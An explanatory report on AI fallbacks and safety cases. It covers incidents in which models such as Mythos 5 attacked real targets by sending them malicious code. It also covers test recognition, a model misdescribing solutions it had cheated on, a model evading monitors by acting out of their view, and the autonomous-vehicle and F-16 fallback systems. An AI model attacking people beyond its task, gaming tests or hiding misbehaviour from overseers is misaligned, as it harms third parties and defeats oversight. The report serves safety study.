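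Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and the cyber filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents. The filter for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed the most serious one, Mythos 5. These are good results for the filters, but a monitor that catches these incidents may still miss a different one.

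A safe outcome can also be luck. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When the company restarted the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original run alone would have looked like evidence that the model stops once it identifies a target as real.

### What models say and what they do

An obvious way to expose a misaligned model is to ask it what it thinks of an action. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers took the AISI run in which Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project and stopped it just before the model submitted the malicious code. Long-running agents work from summaries of their earlier actions, so the researchers inserted into the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating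 that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

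Correct answers about harm didn't predict harmless behaviour, which is a serious problem for a developer who relies on interviews with a model. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it continue with its task. All the faulty arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They say their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

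As with shutdown, the failures here could come from resistance or from unclear instructions. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the task. In re-runs starting partway through the incident, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Unclear permission explains much of Opus 4.7's behaviour but less of that of Mythos 5, which sometimes attacked even when its own summary ruled that out.

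### Better training or recognising the test

Later models did much better. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
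| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are all newer than Mythos 5. The zeros need careful interpretation, however. When GPT-5.5 didn't carry out an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might succeed. The newer Claude models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or against the rules.

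Anthropic suggests, as a hypothesis, that its training may deserve some of the credit. In a study of its own incidents, it found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but the problem had become less common over successive models. Adding more exercises in good behaviour to the training reduced it further on a test kept separate from the training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company took a similar view of the AISI incident in October.

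AISI accepts that the rates fell but isn't confident about why. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because of it. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time.

Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises the test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. For its attack rate to be 0.3% rather than Mythos 5's 60%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing so, but recognition alone seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

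In Anthropic's own simulation, which imitated the company's Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. A much lower rate of recognition, 62.5% of runs, would be enough to explain this whole difference. The results also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs in one simulation and took severely harmful actions in about 30% in another, so neither figure can serve as its general rate of misbehaviour.

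Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may do things that it would never do to real people. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) likewise reports more unsanctioned attacks in a pre-release test than with earlier OpenAI models. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

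A model's claim to be in a simulation is a weaker excuse for harmful behaviour than it seems, because Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model makes this claim. This seems right to the extent that the model's judgement about what is real is unreliable.

A more direct way to separate the two explanations is to change only what the model believes about being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) tried this with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.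 If it holds up, recognising a test can strongly affect one model and barely affect the version before it, so developers would have to measure the effect again for each release.

Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most tasks in a wider set. An automatic grader marked a few runs as cheating, and peralice at first thought the grader was mistaken because the model's account of its work was so convincing. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and the grader was right.

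Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a reviewer with tools for examining the model's internal activity found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. These figures don't measure whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema argues that Anthropic should report this too, because without it nobody can work out how much to discount a good audit.

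## Vehicles and aircraft whose fallback has been used

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided in advance what would count as a safe failure. Fighter jets have used their fallbacks near real mountains, and driverless cars have used theirs in real traffic, so their records can show whether the fallbacks were actually safe. The jets' record is very good, and the cars' record is mixed.

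### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers trust. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

- **The primary controller** does the job. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot.
- **The backup controller** always has a safe response ready, such as braking.
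- **The monitor** watches for an approaching breach of a safety limit.
- **The decision logic** chooses whose commands reach the machine.

One common version checks every command from the primary controller before the machine obeys it:

1. Predict where the machine will be a moment from now if it obeys.
2. Simulate the backup controller taking over from there.
3. Pass the command on if the simulated path stays within the safety limits and ends in a state the machine can safely remain in. A car could be standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop, but it could be circling at a safe height.
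4. Otherwise, let the backup controller take over immediately.

If the backup works from the starting state, it will work from every later state. Either the new command passes the check, and the backup will still work a moment later, or the backup follows a path that the previous check found safe. As with a shield, the proof requires an accurate model and a safe action in every state the machine can reach. It assumes nothing about the primary controller, so engineers can replace a neural network in that role without repeating the proof.

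The decision logic also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the danger recedes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can wear out parts and alarm passengers. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until a stated condition holds, such as a clear path ahead or a reset by a person.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a Simplex system in which the pilot is the primary controller.

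The system compares the aircraft's position with an onboard terrain map and continuously predicts the path of an emergency recovery. When that path, plus a safety buffer, would touch the terrain, the system takes over, rolls the wings level, and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

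Earlier systems only gave warnings. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 had six of them, with no change in the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and conscious pilots often got warnings too early and learned to ignore them or switch them off.

The designers of Auto GCAS measured when pilots would pull up by themselves. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured the time available, where zero means a recovery that just scrapes the ground. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention doesn't interrupt anything the pilot wanted to do. Air Force Magazine gives the working range as 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, which is too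 short for a person to react but long enough for a computer.

The collision avoidance system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because the system protects nobody when it is off, and one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 NASA presentation, Skoog explains that doing no harm means the system should take over only when it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. By 2009, a test aircraft had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight over 22 years of development.

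Because of these priorities, the system is designed not to act during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow to pull up, or when a component it depends on has failed. If it acted on faulty navigation data, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying. So the guarantee does not mention a third case, in which the system is inactive and the pilot has no protection.

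In the latest count, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports this figure and Israel's decision to fit the system to its own F-16s. An undated company page gives the same total, so the count may not include the most recent cases. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

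The saves are fairly convincing because the system acts only when less than a second remains, so nearly all of these cases would otherwise have ended in a crash. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but checking that would require a count of the crashes that happened despite it.

An either-or guarantee suits ground collision avoidance unusually well. The hazard is easy to define, stationary and mapped. A safe recovery nearly always exists because a fast jet can climb and the air above it is usually empty. A single manoeuvre is enough, and pilots already learn it in training. The fallback lasts only seconds, after which someone can normally fly the aircraft again.

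### What a driverless car does when it gives up

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the standard definitions, describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane, pull over to the roadside or, if it still can, return to its depot.

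This definition concerns the risk of a crash, so a car blocking an ambulance could satisfy it. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work on backup controllers for driverless cars similarly focused on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable part of the road and checking that the next manoeuvre is possible. A car that stops in front of a fire station can pass all of these checks.

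### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise described what happened next in a recall report that November to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. In January 2024 it published a more detailed analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The sequence was as follows:

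1. The car braked hard but ran into the pedestrian, and then stopped.
2. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision from the side. It also failed to keep track of the pedestrian, who was now under the car.
3. After a side collision, the software's response was to pull over out of traffic. The car drove forward about 20 feet at less than 8 miles per hour, dragging her along.

The human driver largely caused the first collision, but the fallback caused further serious injury. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

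An F-16's system can stay inactive when its data are unreliable because a pilot is flying the aircraft. The Cruise car had no driver, so it had to select a fallback using the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions annually. An ordinary test programme would be very unlikely to reveal a fault this rare, but someone who listed the situations where pulling over is dangerous might have thought of it.

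### Waymo cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the cut affected up to 130,000 electricity customers and that driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

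Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation of its decision from a person at the company. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

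Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10, so a car hardly waits. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute for ten minutes, 200 requests are still waiting at the end, and the last car to ask waits five minutes. A car that blocks a junction for that long also delays the traffic behind it, possibly including other Waymo cars.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park where appropriate, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. The company has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the fallback rate, but it also means that a person will double-check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution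 in its early days and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. This seems reasonable, because an earthquake could put out the lights, block roads and cut the data links that the cars use to ask for help, just when emergency services most need the streets clear.

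### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some apparently ran out of charge in the middle of the road. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that witnesses saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes. Waymo employees and city emergency services needed several hours to reach the cars and clear the road. Two other Waymo cars caught fire after driving over fireworks, one with a passenger, who got out unharmed. Trock relies on news reports and social media posts, so the number of cars and the cause of each stop are less certain than in the other two cases.

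Like the robot with a dead battery, a car that has run out of charge is passively safe. But it has lost its other fallbacks, because it can no longer pull over or make way for a fire engine. Designers therefore have to make the fallback start while the car still has enough charge to reach a suitable place.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* proposes looking beyond the next manoeuvre and checking whether a command would still leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. A similar check on battery charge might have kept some cars away from the fireworks. It would have needed a traffic forecast, though, and it wouldn't have helped a car that was already boxed in and couldn't drive to a charger.

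### Blocked ambulances and new rules

Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. The agency had recorded cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency vehicles, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. Companies were to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month. The letter specified no penalties, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* points out, although the agency said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

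The letter covers two kinds of failure that need different remedies. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has failed to notice that it should stop. One that blocks an ambulance may have noticed the problem and used its fallback, in which case better detection might only make it stop sooner. NHTSA doesn't say how many incidents of each kind there were.

Emergency service leaders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin had told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding" (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). They described cars that broke traffic rules or froze on busy roads. More incidents don't necessarily mean worse cars, since the fleets have also grown. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying more cars in 15 US cities, where they kept meeting situations they had no set response for (The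 Star, 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*).

Texas had already introduced rules that require licences and emergency response plans and strengthen state oversight of fleets, as described in EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The 2025 state law behind them also requires operators to declare that their cars can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. That requirement alone would not keep a road clear, because a car blocking an ambulance may already be in a minimal risk condition. The emergency response plans address the problem more directly, since they concern how operators and emergency services will deal with a car that is in the way.

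### Where stopping is safe, and for how many

The Cruise car pulled over when it should have stayed still, and many of the Waymo cars in the power cut stayed still when they should have moved on or pulled over. Always stopping in place, or always pulling over, would have prevented one of these failures and repeated the other. A driverless car therefore has to judge its surroundings to fail safely, often just after misjudging them. The F-16 mostly avoids this difficulty because a single manoeuvre suits almost every case.

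How long a car stays stopped also matters. A careful human driver might stop for ten seconds at a dark junction, but a car that stays there for ten minutes is an obstruction. A guarantee that a car will fail safely should therefore specify where it may stop and how soon somebody will move it.

The number of cars that stop at once matters as much. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 spends about nine hours a year stuck in the road, or 0.1% of the time. If the cars get stuck at unrelated times, about one is stuck at any given moment. If they all get stuck on the same evening, the city has 1,000 stuck cars at once. The fallback rate per car is the same in both cases, so a test that examines one car at a time can't distinguish them. Power cuts and fireworks displays affect many cars at once, which makes the second case more likely.

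Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, observes that some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis during the power cut, so somebody may have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the cars and their remote assistants treat each vehicle as independent. Waymo's decision to park its fleet and bring the cars back in waves was a fallback for the whole fleet, but it came after the streets were congested.

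Aircraft designers met the same problem on a smaller scale. If two F-16s are close together, pulling one up could cause a mid-air collision. Air Force Magazine describes a companion system for training flights that chooses among nine manoeuvres. The aircraft continuously exchange data to determine which manoeuvre each will make. This is manageable for a few jets in open sky, but hundreds of taxis in a traffic jam would have far fewer safe moves.

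### What crash rates and incident reports leave out

Waymo defends its record by pointing to more than 100 million miles of driverless travel and better road safety. The strongest published evidence of better safety is a 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Most of the researchers were at Waymo, and the 85% figure is imprecise because serious crashes are rare, but the differences are too large to dismiss. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet needs to drive several hundred million miles before its record provides much evidence about its death rate.

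These results are consistent with the complaints from the emergency services. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will have few crashes, and it will also block more roads. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrives late, the death doesn't appear in the car's crash rate. Nor does a good average over ordinary days show how a fleet would behave in an earthquake. A fair comparison with human drivers would count the harm on both sides, including the delays that human drivers cause, and the available records don't make that possible:

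| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS saves | Pilots and aircraft saved | Needless pull-ups; crashes the system didn't prevent |
| Waymo's account of the power cut | Dark junctions crossed | Requests for confirmation; cars that got stuck, and for how long |
| Crash-rate studies | Crashes per mile | Blocked roads; delays to emergency vehicles |
| NHTSA's letter | Types of interference | The number of incidents; miles driven; effects on patients |

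The conclusion could depend heavily on the missing figures. If one dark junction in 100 led to a request for confirmation, Waymo's staff had about 70 requests to answer that Saturday, which would suggest that the company had far too few people on duty. If it was one in five, they had about 1,400, which would suggest that the cars sent requests too often.

US Senator Markey (2026) investigated the remote staff who assist driverless cars and found the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". Asking a person for help is one of these cars' main fallbacks, so nobody outside the companies can work out a fallback rate without knowing how often the cars do it. Markey also found that companies had different standards for the staff's qualifications and for acceptable delays in the connection. He asked NHTSA to open its own investigation.

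Even an official report may omit the failure of the fallback. In its first reports on the October 2023 collision, Cruise told NHTSA that a human driver threw a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, which braked, hit her and stopped, but did not mention that the car had dragged her. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports, and it paid a further $500,000 fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

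## Company risk reports and the branch that supports them

Regulators can judge driverless cars partly by their accidents. Nobody wants to wait for an accident to judge an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, so its developer has to argue beforehand that the model is safe enough to use. In this argument, called a safety case, the developer specifies the system, the setting and the outcomes that must not happen, then divides the conclusion into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that someone can examine.

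In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments open to AI developers into four kinds:

- Inability: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one, but the measures around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model wouldn't try, even if it could succeed.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned the developer's trust judge the model to be safe.

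They expected developers to begin with inability and to rely more on the other arguments as models became more capable. The safety case based on debate, for example, relies mainly on trustworthiness. The control argument is itself an either-or claim that either the model behaves well or its developers catch its misbehaviour before it does great harm.

### Which argument carries the case

If a developer joins several of these arguments with "or", a catastrophe happens only when all of them fail. That makes the conclusion sturdier, but it also makes it hard to see which argument is doing the work. Suppose two companies each rely on inability, control and trustworthiness, and someone could put a number on the chance that each argument fails:

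| Company | Model is able to do the harm | Nothing stops it | Model tries | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Y | 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.25% |

Both companies can truthfully report a risk of 0.25%. If each then builds a new model that is certainly able to do the harm, and nothing else changes, the risk doubles to 0.5% at Company Y but rises a hundredfold to 25% at Company X. Someone who had seen only the overall figures would have no reason to expect this difference.

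Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the arguments fail independently. A model that is good at deception might use that skill to hide what it can do, get past the monitors and behave well in tests. If the same skill would defeat both Company Y's monitors and its checks on the model's motives, the chance that both fail could be as high as 5%, ten times the 0.5% that multiplication gives. Deference has the same weakness if the advisers share the model's training, since they may share its faults.

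### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combined inability, control and trustworthiness in a single case. The 186-page report covers the models the company had by 15 July. The two that mattered most for misalignment were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. The danger is that a model misuses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that raises the risk of later disaster, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight routes to this, including poisoning the training data of future models, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions within governments.

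Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and careless code. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this too narrow. He points to failures at OpenAI in which AI systems corrupted a training pipeline, mostly as a side effect of what they were doing. A reader who cares about all disasters, whatever the model's motives, therefore also needs an argument about accidents.

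For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that the company fails to prevent.

It then adds up three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to expect. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, so that it affects a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, so that it needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The claims fit together like this:

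- Misalignment risk is low.
  - Misalignment that arises naturally and acts by one of the eight routes adds very little risk.
    - Known misalignment: the expected harm is low (Claim 2), and the company is likely to prevent any catastrophe (Claim 5).
    - Unknown, severe and pervasive: it very probably doesn't exist (Claim 3), and the company is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it does (Claim 6).
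    - Unknown, severe and context-dependent: the expected harm is low (Claim 4), and the company is likely to prevent any catastrophe (Claim 5).
  - The eight routes cover the danger well enough (Claim 7).
  - Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose adds little risk (Claim 8).

Anthropic adds the three kinds together, so each must be small. Within each kind it multiplies the factors, so one very small factor is enough to make that kind small. The tree therefore has an "and" at the top and an "or" below it, and the "or" hides the same thing as it does for Companies X and Y.

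Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. This is an inability argument about hiding rather than about causing harm. Anthropic supports it with tests in which the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, because a clean record is good evidence only if the model can't hide misbehavior well.

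In Claim 5, Anthropic expects that a model trying to cause reversible harm would make many attempts, many of them where the company monitors its models, and that the monitors would catch at least one and staff would then deal with the problem. Suppose half of all attempts happen under monitoring and the monitors catch a fifth of those, so each attempt has a 10% chance of discovery. After 20 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But a model that knows where the monitors are, and acts only elsewhere, can make any number of attempts with no chance of discovery. The argument also doesn't work for harm that takes only one attempt, because the monitors don't get repeated chances to catch it. Anthropic handles irreversible threats separately, including a model's escape, and Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from escaping.

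Anthropic's reasons for Claim 3 deserve more credit, because it has four of them and they draw on different evidence:

1. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe and pervasive misalignment.
2. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice.
3. The way the company trained these particular models was unlikely to produce misalignment that first appeared after training.
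4. The alignment assessment gave many opportunities for such misalignment to show itself, and it found none.

The company says the first and fourth pieces of evidence make such misalignment "unlikely", the others only "somewhat unlikely", and all of them together "very unlikely". This is a reasonable way to combine separate pieces of evidence, but the first and fourth aren't fully separate. Both depend on people noticing visible misbehaviour, so a model that hid its misbehaviour well would defeat both.

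Claim 6 is weaker, as Anthropic's "somewhat likely" suggests. Mowshowitz objects that a company that has failed to detect pervasive misalignment is unlikely to be limiting the damage. That seems right. Claim 6 is needed only if Claim 3 is false, and in that case it should count for very little.

Anthropic itself lists the main weaknesses. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their capabilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale. They may also recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Taken at face value, the claims imply a very low risk from the eight routes, but the company settled on "low" because of its uncertainty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company had rated misalignment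 risk "very low" six months earlier.

Events soon tested the claim that someone would notice. Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's exercises in late July, after the report's cut-off date, and Anthropic had not yet examined those transcripts when it published. Its own searches also had gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the fourth of its incidents only because they were gathering transcripts to share with an outside evaluator. The evidence was already in the transcripts, so the company could have missed these attacks even if Claim 1 was entirely true. The attacks don't refute Claim 5, which is mainly about models at work inside the company, because they happened in test exercises. But they do suggest that a company needs separate evidence that somebody would notice what a monitor could see.

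### The same conclusion for a different reason

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

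The difference in reasoning hardly matters for the models of July 2026. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, it is safe in that respect whether or not its monitors work. This is an ordinary inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' terms, and Anthropic's Claim 1 is partly one too.

The difference matters for the next model because companies work hard to make each model more capable and almost always succeed, while alignment training and monitoring may not improve. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. If METR is right, Anthropic's position in July resembled that of Company X. Its low rating then can't carry over to a stronger model unless someone shows that the model still lacks the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards are now good enough that the rating doesn't depend on the model lacking them.

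Showing that a model can't do something also gets harder as models improve, because a test can demonstrate a limit only while models fail it. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research could no longer distinguish between models because their scores were too high. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence.

In its first report of this kind, a 2025 pilot about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to later models within a stated scope, according to METR's (2025) summary. This is sensible as long as the scope matches the argument. If the conclusion depends on the models' inability, the scope has to end at roughly the capability of the tested models, even if later ones are trained in a similar way.

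Timing is also a problem. The August report described models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published its opinion on 20 October, more than three months later. By 9 November, Anthropic had written a system card, a published account of a model's abilities and risks, for its newer Claude Mythos 5.2. A user of that model who relied on METR's October opinion would have been using a judgement about its predecessors' limits.

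METR had already agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the argument for it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the February report's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Much of the evidence came from a survey of only 16 employees. The questions were coarse, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had indicated that the model wasn't capable enough and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field. So inability supported this verdict too, but part of the support came from several months of evidence after release, which no company can have before it releases a model.

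### Commitments that wait for a threshold

Companies have tried to prepare for stronger models by promising that if a model crosses a capability threshold, certain safeguards will apply. Like any "if A then G" claim, this means that either no model has crossed the threshold or the safeguards are in place. Until a model crosses the threshold, the first branch holds, so even a company with no safeguards could keep the promise.

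Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the 2025 pilot report. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, so the report was "not currently load-bearing" under the policy. To its credit, the company wrote the report anyway, as practice for obligations that might come later.

Everything then depends on who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and on how precisely anyone can tell. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026, and the August report lists a revised threshold for automated research among the changes since February. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the current wording. There are two ways to meet it:

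- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, so that one year brings the progress of two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In August, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed AI progress accelerating by less than a factor of two, the early warning threshold. METR, which saw the private version of the risk report, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year of research produces 11 days less progress than two ordinary years. Nobody can measure AI progress that finely, so this evidence can't settle whether the threshold was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*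 (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

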